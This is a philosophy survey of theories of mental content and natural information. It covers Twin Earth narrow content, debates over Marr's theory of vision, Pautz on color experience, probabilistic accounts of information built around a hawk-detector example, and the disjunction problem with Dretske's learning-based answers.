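Philosophers who want psychology to treat duplicates alike have usually looked for a special *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside a person. Fodor had once defined it as a function that takes an environment and gives the ordinary content that a thought would have there. For the thought that Smith and twin-Smith share,

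$$f(\text{Smith's part of the wood}) = \text{H}_2\text{O}, \qquad f(\text{twin-Smith's part}) = \text{XYZ}$$

The disjunctive content joins the values of this function with "or". Aydede thinks it can play the role of narrow content, and unlike a function from environments to contents, it is about ordinary things in the world.

It also seems to be the right content for explaining what people do. Smith and twin-Smith both kneel at the stream because they are thirsty and think there is water in it. An explanation that mentioned H₂O would cover only one of them. Egan reports a similar example from Brian Loar, who imagines finding a diary that could be from either planet. In one entry, the diarist writes that there will be no swimming that day because the water is too rough. We can understand why she stayed on the beach, and predict what she would do the next day, without knowing whether the water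 was H₂O or XYZ.

This shows only that the difference between the liquids is sometimes irrelevant. Duplicates could still differ in content. Egan imagines two telephone answering machines with identical wiring. One, for the singles market, says "I love you." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and says "Isle of View." The machines produce the same sounds, yet linguists would rightly count these as different messages. Similarly, someone could accept Loar's explanation of why the diarist didn't swim and still hold that her entry is false if the sea was made of the wrong liquid.

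Disjunctive content counts some of what seem to be errors as correct. If the alien spaceship moves Smith to the other side of the wood and he calls a stream there "water", most philosophers would say that he has made a mistake. But if his thought was always about H₂O or XYZ, he is right. He would become wrong only if he learned some chemistry and began to use the word more selectively.

To accommodate the usual verdict, Aydede allows a second kind of informational content, for which we hold the local environment fixed. Smith's state then carries the information that there is H₂O in front of him. Aydede thinks the disjunctive content is better for explaining behavior, while the local content is better for explaining how people find their way around the world in which they live. (He also uses the disjunctive kind to explain how people can think about things that don't exist, since it isn't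 limited to what is in their surroundings.)

This may appeal to anyone who wants to keep both sets of intuitions. But it makes the kind of content we use depend on our purpose, and for the local kind we have to decide which parts of the environment to hold fixed. Aydede doesn't think this makes the information less legitimate, because once we have made those choices, what the state carries information about is a factual question. He does, however, give up the hope of a single answer to what Smith's thought is about.

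### Shadows and cracks

David Marr's theory of vision, published in 1982, led to a similar dispute about states much simpler than Smith's thought, which involves a word and a concept. Marr wanted to explain how the visual system gets from the flat images on the retinas to a representation of objects in three dimensions. He described a series of stages, each using the output of an earlier one to make more of the scene explicit.

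Tyler Burge used Marr's work to argue for *anti-individualism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains as the thesis that the natures of most representational mental states depend on things that an individual's own body and other characteristics do not determine. In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), Burge imagines a person in whom small, thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state. In another world there are no such shadows, and because conditions or the laws of optics are different, cracks of a similar size cause the same state in her duplicate. Burge concludes that the first person sees something as a shadow, while her duplicate sees something as a crack.

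As Egan presents the argument, Burge starts from the claim that Marr's theory gives visual states content and identifies that content by the physical conditions that normally cause the state. Different conditions could regularly have caused the same events in the eyes and nervous system. If they had, the visual state would have had a different content. So if the theory classifies visual states by their content, it puts physical duplicates in the two environments in different visual states.

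Burge accepts that a shadow can affect someone's mind only through the light that reaches her eyes, and that this light affects both duplicates' bodies in the same way. But Egan points out that scientists often classify things by more than their inner structure. Geologists, for example, distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. She thinks Burge is entitled to ask whether psychologists classify visual states in a similar way.

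Gabriel Segal replied in *Seeing What is not There* (1989) that the visual state represents the same thing in both worlds, a broader property that covers both cracks and shadows. The necessary-condition account supports him if both causes are relevant alternatives, since neither a shadow nor a crack is then necessary for the state. Burge can reply that what a visual state represents depends on its normal cause, which in the first world is a shadow, even if a crack could occasionally produce the same state there.

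Segal's proposal sounds more natural than "H₂O or XYZ" because a crack and a thin shadow are both obviously thin dark lines on a surface, and we can describe that shared feature without the word "or". We could also call the liquid in the wood "clear, drinkable stuff". A disjunction of causes may therefore be just a clumsy description of one property that the causes share.

The two views also differ about mistakes. If someone in the first world comes across a rare crack and goes into the same visual state, Burge can say that she misperceives the crack as a shadow. On Segal's view, her visual state is accurate, because there is a thin dark line in front of her, though she may then falsely judge that it is a shadow. It isn't obvious that early vision needs to be capable of misperceiving a crack as a shadow.

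Altschul (2015) defends Burge by arguing that if perceptual anti-individualism is true, a perceptual state can't represent a disjunctive property of the kind that would rule out error. This may help Burge explain misperception, but it is unlikely to persuade Segal, who doesn't accept that Marr's theory supports anti-individualism.

Egan has a different objection to Segal. She thinks his broader contents would have to be "wildly disjunctive", with a disjunct for every possible normal cause of the state. Cracks and shadows are both thin and dark, but if the laws of optics were strange enough, something thick and bright might produce the same image. The causes would then share only the pattern they produce on the retina. Segal himself says that what a stage represents is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. Egan finds it hard to see what the next stage could do with a long disjunction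 that it could not do with the pattern.

Her own view is that Burge and Segal both go wrong at the start, because Marr's theory doesn't classify visual states by their content. In Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, she supports this with Marr's description of what the retina computes:

$$\nabla^2 G * I(x, y)$$

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the intensity of the light at each point of the image, *G* is a bell-shaped function that smooths the image, and ∇² measures how the intensity changes around each point. The result changes sign where the intensity changes suddenly. If a shadow and a crack produce the same *I*, the formula gives the same result for both, and it has no term for either. Marr called the formula an adequate description of what the retina does from an information-processing point of view.

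Marr calls some of the early states "edges" and "bars", but he warns that individually they do not reliably correspond to the boundaries of objects, and Egan argues that the theory treats them as uninterpreted structures. Theorists specify what these structures represent in an explanatory model, which they add to show how the mechanism manages to see. To explain how vision works here, a theorist would mention the features that normally cause its states, such as shadows, while a theorist in the other world would mention cracks. Marr's account of the mechanism would be true of both people.

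Egan takes from Martin Davies an example of two physically identical components in different creatures. The "visex", part of one creature's visual system, works out the shape of a surface from small differences between the images in the two eyes. The "audex", part of the other creature's auditory system, works out properties of sounds. Swapping the components would not change either creature's behavior. Egan concludes that they perform the same computation, even though one deals with surfaces and the other with sounds.

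Is a theory that is equally true of the visex and the audex still a theory of vision? Egan would say that it becomes one when we add an interpretation. Somebody could also interpret the same states as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets, but that doesn't count against the interpretation in terms of surfaces, because only the interpretation in terms of surfaces answers the theorist's original question.

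On Egan's view, then, the duplicates can be in the same computational state while their states have different contents. This is compatible with the necessary-condition account of information. We can identify a state by its place in a computation and then investigate what must have been present when it occurred. We can't work this out from the formula alone, because the formula doesn't include the shadows and the cracks.

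### The same outer feature with different inner states

Twin Earth keeps the inner state the same and changes its outer cause. Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, does the reverse. He argues against a theory of conscious experience that Dretske and Michael Tye defended in different versions. On this theory, what an experience is like depends entirely on which properties it represents, and it represents the properties that the senses track. Dretske takes these to be the properties that the inner state has the biological function of indicating, while Tye takes them to be the properties that would cause the state under optimal conditions.

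Pautz's argument uses the *opponent process theory* of color vision. The retina has three types of cone, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. According to the theory, later stages add and subtract the cones' outputs to form two channels. When one channel fires above its base rate, things look reddish, and when it fires below that rate, they look greenish. The other channel does the same for yellowish and bluish. Activity of +0.6 in the red-green channel and −0.4 in the yellow-blue channel, for example, gives an experience that is 60% reddish and 40% bluish. Something looks pure red when the red-green channel is positive and the other is in neutral balance. (Pautz says that this version of the theory is certainly too simple, since recordings from nerve cells don't match it exactly, but he thinks other examples would serve as well.)

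Natural selection favored channels that make fruit easy to pick out from leaves, but many slightly different channels would have done this equally well. Pautz therefore imagines a nearby possible world in which a few mutations went differently. People there have the same cones as we do but different wiring after the cones. Maxwell in our world and Twin Maxwell in the other look at squares that reflect light in the same way.

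| | Maxwell | Twin Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| Way the square reflects light | Same | Same |
| Activity of the cones | Same | Same |
| Red-green channel | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Yellow-blue channel | +0.5 | 0 |
| Experience, if the channels determine it | Balanced orange | Pure red |
| Experience, if the tracked property determines it | Orange | Orange |

Pautz argues that the two men have different experiences. The opponent process theory explains why some colors look like mixtures and others don't, why nothing normally looks reddish-green, and why staring at red leaves a greenish afterimage. He thinks the theory explains these facts only if activity in the opponent channels plays a direct role in determining what experience is like.

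Pautz's second argument is about behavior. Suppose another surface looks orange to Maxwell in much the same way as the square does. In Twin Maxwell, the square puts one channel in neutral balance but the other surface does not, so he is less inclined than Maxwell to sort them together. Pautz thinks that people with the same color experiences have the same dispositions to sort colored things, so he concludes that the men's experiences differ.

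Yet each man's visual system works as it evolved to, and the same property of the square normally causes the state he is in. So on both Dretske's version and Tye's, the two men represent the same color and should have the same experience. Pautz thinks the same problem arises for pain. Doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles how much it hurts, whereas the intensity of pain rises linearly with the firing rate in many areas of the cortex.

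If the argument succeeds, it refutes the claim that the tracked property fixes what an experience is like, but it does not show that the men's states carry different information about the square. If the lighting and the way their eyes work are held fixed, neither man would be in his state unless the square reflected light in that way, so both states can carry the information that it does. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electric one indicate the same temperature through different internal states. The necessary-condition account allows this, since it does not require all indicators of a feature to have the same internal state. Pautz also allows that experience is a matter of what we represent. He holds that Maxwell represents the square as reddish-yellow and his twin represents it as red, and that no physical relation to the square explains the difference.

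A defender of the tracking theory could insist that the square looks orange to both men and explain their sorting by something that happens after the experience. Pautz says he can't conceive of two normal people who have the same color experiences but *totally* different dispositions. But in his own example the dispositions differ only slightly and in rare conditions, so the appeal to behavior is weaker than it sounds. The defender would still need another explanation of why colors look mixed or pure, and Pautz doubts that there is one outside the brain.

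Pautz considers the reply that conditions are optimal for Maxwell but not for his twin, and that his twin sees the square wrongly. He answers that both visual systems evolved naturally and serve their owners equally well, so there is no reason to favor Maxwell's. If only one set of channels were right, our ancestors would have been extraordinarily lucky to evolve it.

Another reply is that each channel represents something separately, so +1.0 and 0 together represent a different color from +0.5 and +0.5. But Pautz can stipulate that +1.0 in the twin's red-green channel tracks what +0.5 tracks in Maxwell's, and that 0 in the twin's other channel tracks what +0.5 tracks in Maxwell's other channel. The two men's channels would then track the same things with different values, like thermometers with different scales.

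The reply that fits the case best is that experience depends on both the property a state tracks and the role the state plays inside the person. This allows Maxwell and his twin to have different experiences. Pautz objects that nobody has given a general rule for getting from these two factors to a particular experience of color or pain, like the rule for combining two forces into one. With or without such a rule, anyone who gives this reply accepts that the tracked property alone does not determine the experience.

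## Accounts that require only a change in probability

Suppes objected that no real instrument, even one that works properly, excludes every alternative to what it indicates. He was responding to Barry Loewer's illustration of Dretske's definition, in which the click of a Geiger counter gives the emission of an alpha ray a probability of 1. In real counting experiments, physicists expect some false alarms and some misses, and the counter's efficiency is never 100%. By Dretske's definition, no click would then carry the information that there was an alpha ray. Suppes thought it absurd to conclude that the experiment had conveyed no information.

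Dretske can set aside a weak spring or a broken wire as a change in the channel conditions, but Suppes was talking about errors that nobody can trace to a cause and remove. Scientists have been developing a theory of such errors since the eighteenth century, and they routinely report a measured angle or mass with a standard error. Dretske had written that nobody would hesitate to say that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that the attendant could at most know the reading. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, even the more cautious claim that the pressure is within some limited range around the reading has a probability below 1, because some probability always lies outside that range.

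### A hawk detector

Suppose a farmer installs a detector meant to beep when a hawk flies over her hens. Hawks make up 2% of the birds that fly over. The detector beeps at 95% of the hawks and at 5% of the other birds. Let *r* be a beep and *F* the state in which the passing bird is a hawk.

Out of 10,000 birds, 200 are hawks, and they set off 190 beeps. The other 9,800 birds set off 490. So only 190 of the 680 beeps come with a hawk:

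$$P(F \mid r) = \frac{.95 \times .02}{(.95 \times .02) + (.05 \times .98)} = \frac{.019}{.068} \approx .28$$

But a beep is 19 times as likely if the bird is a hawk as if it is not, a *likelihood ratio* of .95/.05 = 19. Before the beep, the odds of a hawk were 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49, which is again a probability of about .28.

We can also measure the change in bits:

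$$\log_2 \frac{P(F \mid r)}{P(F)} = \log_2 \frac{.279}{.02} \approx 3.8 \text{ bits}$$

This is the *pointwise information* that the beep carries about a hawk. A detector with no false positives would supply $\log_2(1/.02)$, or about 5.6 bits, so this one supplies about two thirds of the maximum.

According to the account that requires a probability of 1, the beep does not carry the information *that* the bird is a hawk. This is compatible with the graded accounts, according to which the beep carries a good deal of information *about* whether it is a hawk. The farmer has a good reason to look up, but if she believes that the bird is a hawk because of the beep alone, she will usually be wrong.

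The three figures also don't always change together. Suppose that during the autumn migration hawks make up 20% of the birds, and the detector's hit rate and false-positive rate stay the same. The likelihood ratio is still 19. The probability of a hawk given a beep rises to .83, but the pointwise information falls to about 2 bits, because a hawk was already fairly likely before the beep. So calling one reading "more informative" than another is ambiguous.

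### Probable and more probable

Scarantino starts his *probabilistic difference-maker theory* from a distinction of Rudolf Carnap's. Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or it may only make it more probable than it was. On Scarantino's theory, a state carries *incremental* information about a feature, relative to background data *d*, if and only if

$$P(F \mid r, d) \neq P(F \mid d)$$

The condition uses "≠" rather than ">" because a state can also carry negative information. When the detector stays silent, the probability of a hawk drops from .02 to about .001, a change of −4.2 bits. Scarantino calls the resulting probability, $P(F \mid r, d)$, the *overall support* that the state gives the feature. Dretske required both an increase in probability and an overall support of 1.

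Scarantino measures incremental information in pointwise bits because Dretske's measure has a flaw. Dretske subtracted the equivocation from the bits that an event generated, but the equivocation is an average over everything that might have happened. Suppose that the employees in his example protect Barbara once in every thousand times she loses, and that this time they do so by writing "Herman" on the memo. On Dretske's measure, the memo carries 2.99 bits, the same as if Herman had lost. Yet it has lowered the probability that Barbara lost from 1/8 to 1/1001, a pointwise change of about −7 bits.

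Scarantino's theory allows a state to carry information about a feature even when the two are only accidentally correlated. If your background data include the fact that all the coins in someone's pocket are silver, then learning that a coin is in that pocket gives you information about what it is made of. Similarly, if all of Herman's children happen to have the measles, Scarantino would presumably say that Alice's being Herman's child carries information about her health for someone who knows about the others. He thinks that requiring laws or reasons confuses information with *reliable* information, which people can count on in the future.

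Scarantino gives up two of Dretske's aims. A belief based on incremental information need not be true, so his theory can't reduce knowledge to information. His theory also doesn't make information independent of possible receivers. He argues that no theory could achieve everything Dretske wanted. If the information in a signal is what someone can learn from it, it must vary with the evidence that person already has.

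### Content as a list of changes

Brian Skyrms proposed in 2010 that the content of a signal is the way it moves the probabilities, which we can write as a vector, with one entry for each possible state of the world. For the detector, with "hawk" first and "not a hawk" second, the contents are roughly

$$\text{beep} = \langle 3.8,\ -0.4 \rangle, \qquad \text{silence} = \langle -4.2,\ 0.03 \rangle$$

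An entry of minus infinity means that the signal rules out the corresponding state. For Skyrms, a signal's propositional content is the disjunction of the states it does not rule out. A beep rules out neither state, so its propositional content is only that the bird is a hawk or not a hawk. The strict account gives much the same disappointing answer, but on Skyrms's view the vector also contains what the disjunction leaves out.

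Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, extends the list to a vector with an entry for every event in a system of correlated events. Smoke's vector has large positive entries for fire, danger and low visibility, and perhaps a negative one for a thunderstorm. Two signs are close in meaning if their vectors are close, as those for dark clouds and low pressure should be. Isaac traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers tried to work out how strongly a string of symbols favored one interpretation over another.

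Isaac also cites an experiment by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who counted how often words occur near each other in a large collection of texts, used the counts to give each word a vector, and tested the vectors on tasks such as the synonym questions in an English exam for foreign students. The best vectors were lists of pointwise information values with every negative entry replaced by zero. Vectors that kept the negative entries did worst. Isaac attributes their poor performance to gaps in the sample of texts and still counts the result in his favor. That may be right, but the successful vectors left out the negative values, which are half of what his theory calls content. On his theory, part of what a beep means is that the bird is less likely to be a sparrow.

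Scarantino has a different objection, that Skyrms's vector omits the final probabilities. A beep that raised the probability of an eagle from .0001 to .0014 would have the same 3.8-bit entry as one that raised the probability of a hawk from .02 to .28, but the farmer would care about the difference. The final probabilities alone aren't enough either, because a signal that changed nothing would still leave every state with some probability. Scarantino therefore includes both the changes and the final probabilities in the content, along with the names of the states.

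### Signs that work locally

Ruth Millikan's *local signs* (2000, 2004) require correlations that persist for a reason within some region or period, though the correlations need not be perfect. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* illustrates why the region matters. Footprints of a certain shape may be an excellent sign of quail in one forest and a much poorer one in a forest where pheasants leave the same prints. Millikan adds that the correlation must be strong enough to have influenced how creatures use the sign, through learning or natural selection. Taken literally, this means that a correlation nobody has yet exploited carries no information. The farmer's new detector would then carry information about hawks only once somebody had begun to rely on it, whereas on Scarantino's definition it does so from its first beep.

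Millikan didn't say exactly what she meant by a correlation. Stegmann says she might have meant either the degree of coincidence, $P(F \mid r)$, which is the probability of the feature *F* given the state *r*, or the degree to which *r* raises the probability of *F*. If predators are present for 20% of alarm calls, but are just as common when there is no call, the degree of coincidence is 20% even though the call doesn't raise the probability of a predator. Nicholas Shea, who built on Millikan's account in 2007, requires that the state raise the feature's probability. He keeps her requirement that the correlation have an underlying reason, but not her requirement that it have influenced anyone.

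Experiments suggest that how well animals learn an association depends on the change in probability. Robert Rescorla played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. When the probability of a shock was .4 with the tone and 0 without it, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. They learned it almost as well when the probability was only .2 with the tone and still 0 without it. But when the probability was .2 both with and without the tone, they hardly learned it at all. The tone coincided with a shock equally often in the last two conditions, so coincidence alone can't explain the difference. The rats in the first two conditions learned a great deal from a tone that, on Dretske's definition, did not carry the information that a shock was coming.

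Probability-raising doesn't fully explain what animals learn. Stegmann points out that a rat that already predicts a shock from a noise will not learn to predict it from a light that always accompanies the noise. Rats also learn to connect illness with tastes much more easily than with sounds. So a theory of information can describe what is available for an animal to learn, but can't predict what it will learn.

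### The most strongly linked feature

A beep changes the probability of many features. One way to get a single content is to pick the feature most strongly linked to the state. As Sebastián and Artiga explain in *Information and Metacognition*, this idea is appealing because any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary, and a comparison between features needs no threshold. Their example is Marius Usher's 2001 theory, which they think captures the intuitions of others, such as Chris Eliasmith. On Usher's theory, a state represents a feature if and only if the feature makes the state more likely than any other feature does, and the state makes the feature more likely than any other state does.

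It matters which way round we calculate the probability. Suppose that crows cause most of the detector's false positives:

| Bird | Share of all birds | Probability of a beep, given this bird | Probability of this bird, given a beep | Pointwise information in a beep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | .02 | **.95** | .28 | **3.8 bits** |
| Crow | .18 | .25 | **.66** | 1.9 bits |
| Any other | .80 | .005 | .06 | −3.8 bits |

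The beep is about crows if we rank the birds by $P(F \mid r)$, because crows are so common, but about hawks if we rank them by $P(r \mid F)$. Ranking by pointwise information always gives the same order as $P(r \mid F)$, because pointwise information equals $\log_2 [P(r \mid F)/P(r)]$ and $P(r)$ is the same for every bird. Usher's first condition uses $P(r \mid F)$, so it selects hawks. His second condition compares the beep with silence, and hawks meet it because a hawk is much more likely given a beep than given silence. So on his theory the beep represents a hawk, even though two thirds of the beeps come with crows.

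The farmer would want that answer, and it does not change with the seasons. If we ranked the birds by $P(F \mid r)$ instead, the beep would switch from being about crows to being about hawks in any month when crows were as rare as hawks. According to Sebastián and Artiga, Usher's approach may also fit the practice of neuroscientists, who often say that a cell in early vision represents whatever stimulus is most likely to produce a strong response.

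But both rankings depend on which features are on the list. Given a beep, the probability that the passing animal is a bird is 1, so if we add "bird" to the list, it comes first by $P(F \mid r)$. Very narrow features tend to rank high on the other ranking. If the detector beeps at 99% of large hawks that fly low on a clear day, then "large hawk flying low on a clear day" ranks above "hawk". Strongest-link theories therefore need a principle for choosing the candidates, much as Dretske needed one for choosing the relevant alternatives.

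Sebastián and Artiga object that these theories can't distinguish a state that represents another inner state from one that is only caused by it. When someone sees a red object move, a brain state for motion helps to produce a later state for a moving red object. They argue that the later state will be linked at least as strongly to the earlier state as to the object, so it will seem to represent the earlier state. Their example isn't ideal, because the state for motion also occurs when blue things move, without leading to the state for a moving red object. But the objection works for a stage specific to moving red objects. In the farmer's detector, the electrical pulse that triggers the loudspeaker is more strongly linked to the beep than any hawk is.

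### Conjunctions, copies and thresholds

Dretske argued that only a probability of 1 respects conjunctions, lets information pass along a chain and avoids an arbitrary threshold. The graded accounts give up the conjunction principle, which holds that a signal carrying the information that A and the information that B also carries the information that A and B. Suppose two guests each have a 40% chance of coming to dinner, independently of each other, and a message then indicates that exactly one is coming. Each guest's probability of coming rises to 50%, while the probability that both are coming falls from 16% to 0. The message therefore carries positive information about each guest coming but negative information about both coming. This would be absurd if the message carried the information *that* each was coming, but it only makes each more likely. A vector can have separate entries for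 "both", "neither" and each guest alone.

Information can also weaken along a chain, as Suppes expected. Suppose the farmer's son shouts at 95% of the beeps and, by mistake, at 5% of the birds that don't set off a beep. If his shouts depend only on the beeps, the probability of a hawk given a shout is .16, and the shout carries 3.0 bits about a hawk, compared with 3.8 for the beep. If a neighbor relays the shouts with the same error rates, the figure falls to 2.5 bits. Even this gradual weakening isn't guaranteed when a signal depends on more than the one before it, as with the cook's "Sorry!"

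榎本 (2022) considers eight such principles of information flow in *自然的情報は間違い可能性をもたないのか？* ("Does natural information lack the possibility of error?"). Probability-raising violates seven of them, including those for conjunction and transitivity, whereas Dretske's definition without background knowledge satisfies all eight. These violations are a serious defect in a foundation for knowledge but less of a problem for a theory of evidence, since nobody expects evidence to obey these principles.

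Scarantino, Skyrms and Isaac don't need a threshold, because any change in probability is enough. Millikan has one, but it depends on which correlations have actually influenced creatures, so she doesn't have to pick a number. None of these accounts settles Dretske's question of when someone *has* the information that a bird is a hawk, rather than some evidence that it is. Scarantino leaves that question to theories of knowledge.

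### Stegmann's objections

Stegmann accepts that changes in probability help to explain how animals learn and behave, but doubts that scientists mean such changes when they speak of information. In one-trial learning, for example, a rat that falls ill after eating a food once avoids it afterwards, even when experimenters caused the illness with X-rays. Scientists also say that hummingbirds learn information about the location of flowers from a single visit. But if probabilities are frequencies, two events occurring together once isn't enough for one to raise the probability of the other.

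Scarantino has an answer to the problem of single cases, because he treats probabilities as the degrees of belief that are rational given the evidence, rather than as frequencies. Suzy's mitten on the path can make it more likely that she is home from school, even if she has never dropped it there before. This may help with the hummingbird. But the theory then needs an account of how much belief a single meal justifies for a rat, and whether the rat's own expectation is rational seems to be a separate question from why it avoids the food.

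Stegmann also argues that probability-raising gives a signal too many contents. The alarm call that vervet monkeys give for eagles raises the probability of an eagle, but also of a feathered animal, a thing with two eyes, and other monkeys running into the bushes. Researchers say only that the call means an eagle or other aerial predator. Stegmann suggests that they have in mind what the call makes other monkeys think of. If so, these researchers are talking about representation, and the graded accounts describe something more basic. (The necessary-condition account is in no better position here, since it too gives each state many contents.)

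The graded accounts also inherit Dretske's difficulty over what kind of probability to use, as Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, points out. Chances that run from the bird to the beep are enough to settle whether a beep raises the probability of a hawk, since it does so exactly when

$$P(r \mid F) > P(r \mid \neg F)$$

But the .28 and the 3.8 bits also depend on how common hawks are, and that depends on which birds we count.

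### Must natural information be true?

When the detector beeps at a crow, the beep still carries 3.8 bits about a hawk. This conflicts with the traditional view, going back to Grice, that natural meaning is never false. Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini argued against that view in "Information without Truth" (2010). 榎本 reports that Dretske, Simon D'Alfonso and Daniel Kraemer defended the traditional view.

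Stegmann presents the problem as a dilemma about "wild" signs, such as a beep that occurs when there is no hawk. If a wild beep carries the information that there is a hawk, then natural information can be false, and we need some other way to distinguish it from representation. If a wild beep doesn't carry that information, then belonging to a type that raises a probability is not enough for a sign to carry information. Millikan takes the second option, since she holds that a sign carries information only if it is connected with its object in the usual way.

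Scarantino thinks that requiring only a change in probability has unacceptable results. Suppose that a patient has a 10% chance each of dengue, measles and flu, and that fever changes these to .01%, 99% and 10.01% respectively. On his reading of Millikan, if the patient turns out to have flu, the fever is a sign of flu and not of measles, although nobody could have learned from it that the patient had flu. If the patient turns out to have dengue, the fever is a sign of dengue, although it made dengue much less likely. Requiring a sign to raise the probability would fix the dengue case, but not the flu case.

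His own solution is that a wild beep carries the information that a hawk is more likely than before, which is true even if the bird is a crow. It doesn't carry the information that there is a hawk. Isaac gives a similar answer for smoke from smoldering grass. The smoke makes fire more likely because smoke and fire are correlated in general, and one case of smoke without fire doesn't change that.

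This removes much of the disagreement, since both sides can accept that the beep never carries the information that there is a hawk when there isn't one. But they still differ about what kind of fact natural information is. Dretske wanted it to be a fact about this particular bird, while Scarantino treats it as a fact about how strongly the beep supports the claim that there is a hawk, relative to certain data. If the farmer can see that the bird is a crow, the beep doesn't make a hawk any more likely relative to what she knows. 榎本 concludes that the two camps are describing different phenomena under one name, which seems fair.

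Isaac suggests that a sign might misrepresent the world if the correlations that gave it its content have since changed, as they would if the number of crows around the farm doubled. He thinks this is a more promising source of error than deception. In one case of deception, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms called such a signal a kind of half-truth, because it raises the probability of a mate but also that of a predator. On the vector account, both changes are part of the signal's content, so the content still matches the world.

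### A share for each twin

Suppose that one in fifty of the women Sam passes is Judy and one in fifty is Trudy, and that nobody else looks like them. When Sam sees the familiar face, the probability of each twin rises from .02 to .5. His experience therefore carries about 4.6 bits of information about each twin, and the graded account favors neither. On Usher's theory, the experience represents neither twin, because the theory's first condition requires that the thing represented make the experience more likely than any alternative does, and the twins make it equally likely.

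If Trudy moves abroad and hardly ever visits, the look makes it almost certain that the woman is Judy. But the look still carries the same number of bits about each twin, because either would be certain to produce it. Only the final probabilities distinguish between the twins, which supports Scarantino's decision to include them as well as the changes in bits.

On the graded account, we don't have to choose between counting Trudy as a relevant alternative and ignoring her, because we can assign her a probability that matches how often she visits. Smith and twin-Smith remain a problem, because the probability of H₂O given the brain state they share still depends on whose encounters we count. Shea and Millikan could count only encounters in Smith's part of the wood, and Scarantino could include Smith's location in the background data, but in each case that restriction, not the brain state,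 rules out XYZ.

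## From carrying information to representing: error and function

At dusk, a walker sees a fox and thinks it is a dog. Her thought is false, so the state in her head that normally occurs when a dog is present must have a content that can be false. Suppose the content of a state is whatever feature is necessary for it. A dog is not necessary, because the state has just occurred without one. At best, "dog or fox" is necessary, and since the animal is a fox, the walker's thought would then be true.

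Every mistake adds to the content in the same way, so if a wolf triggers the state tomorrow, the content becomes "dog, fox or wolf". Philosophers call this difficulty the *disjunction problem*, and Fodor (1984) gave it its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*.

In 1981 Dretske took the content of a belief to be the one piece of information a state carries that is not nested in any other. As Cummins explains in *Covariance II* and the chapters that follow it, this doesn't make error possible, because that piece of information is as true as the rest.

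The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Scott has not mistaken anything for a cat, but his mental state about a cat occurred without a cat there to cause it. A theory of content has to separate the causes that determine what a state is about from those that merely trigger it.

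### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe's 1977 proposal fits tree rings well. A tree usually adds one ring a year, but in a year of terrible weather it may add none. So twelve rings mean that the tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal. Similarly, on Stampe's proposal, a state represents dogs if only dogs would produce it under normal conditions, even if other things might produce it in the dark or after a dose of LSD.

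On this view the walker has made a mistake, because normal conditions for seeing include good light, and in good light she would not have taken the fox for a dog. If she would take a fox for a dog even at noon from three yards away, then perhaps she has no state that represents dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories suggests that her state might instead represent members of the dog family.

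"Normal" is hard to define here. It can't just mean "common", as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out, because the common causes of a state are too varied. A red face, for example, may be caused by sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. Defining normal conditions as those in which the walker makes no mistakes about dogs would be circular, because to find those conditions we would already have to know that her state was about dogs.

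Fodor also asked why the content should stay the same when the conditions change. Even if the state means "dog" in daylight, both dogs and foxes produce it in poor light, so someone could say that it means "dog" by day and "dog or fox" at dusk. The walker would then be right at both times. Stampe needs to explain why daylight should settle what the state means at dusk, and listing good viewing conditions does not explain this.

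### The learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske placed the special conditions in the learning period. While a child is learning to recognize dogs, a teacher makes sure that the light is good and that real dogs, not foxes or stuffed toys, produce the state. The state then carries the information that a dog is present and acquires that content. It keeps the content after training, although other things can now trigger it. The walker finished her training long ago, so her thought about the fox is false.

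Fodor objects that if a fox had run past in poor light on the last day of training, it would have triggered the state, just as a fox did the day after. So even during training, the state could have occurred without a dog. We might as well say that the child learned to recognize dogs or foxes, in which case the child's response to the later fox is not a mistake.

The necessary-condition account requires more than that no fox happened to appear during training. Suppose that one in a hundred animals a child meets is a fox in poor light, and that training takes fifty animals. The probability of meeting no foxes is .99⁵⁰, or about .61, so most children would finish training without a false positive, but only by luck.

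Dretske might reply that the teacher kept foxes away, so they were not relevant alternatives during training. But if their absence matters because the teacher *meant* the child to learn about dogs, the theory explains the child's thoughts by assuming the teacher's. If only the absence itself matters, the content may be too narrow. A child whose teacher owned only terriers would acquire a state that represents terriers, so applying it to a poodle would be an error.

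The theory also faces more practical objections. Children switch back and forth between correct and incorrect uses of a word, so it is hard to say when learning ends. Cummins adds that many creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly. And the theory doesn't cover states a creature has from birth.

### What learning recruits a state to do

Dretske's later theories rely on functions. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease prevents it from secreting any. Similarly, if someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel.

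Unlike a fuel gauge, a state in an animal's brain does not get its function from people. Most theorists of this kind explain biological functions by natural selection. Roughly, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can also give a brain state a function, within one animal's life.

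Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the theory with a rat in a box. When a light is on, the rat can get food by pressing a bar. Some state in the rat already indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has nothing to do with pressing the bar. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause the pressing *because* it indicates that the light is on. Indicating this is then the state's function, and so the state represents that the light is on. Stich describes the result as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

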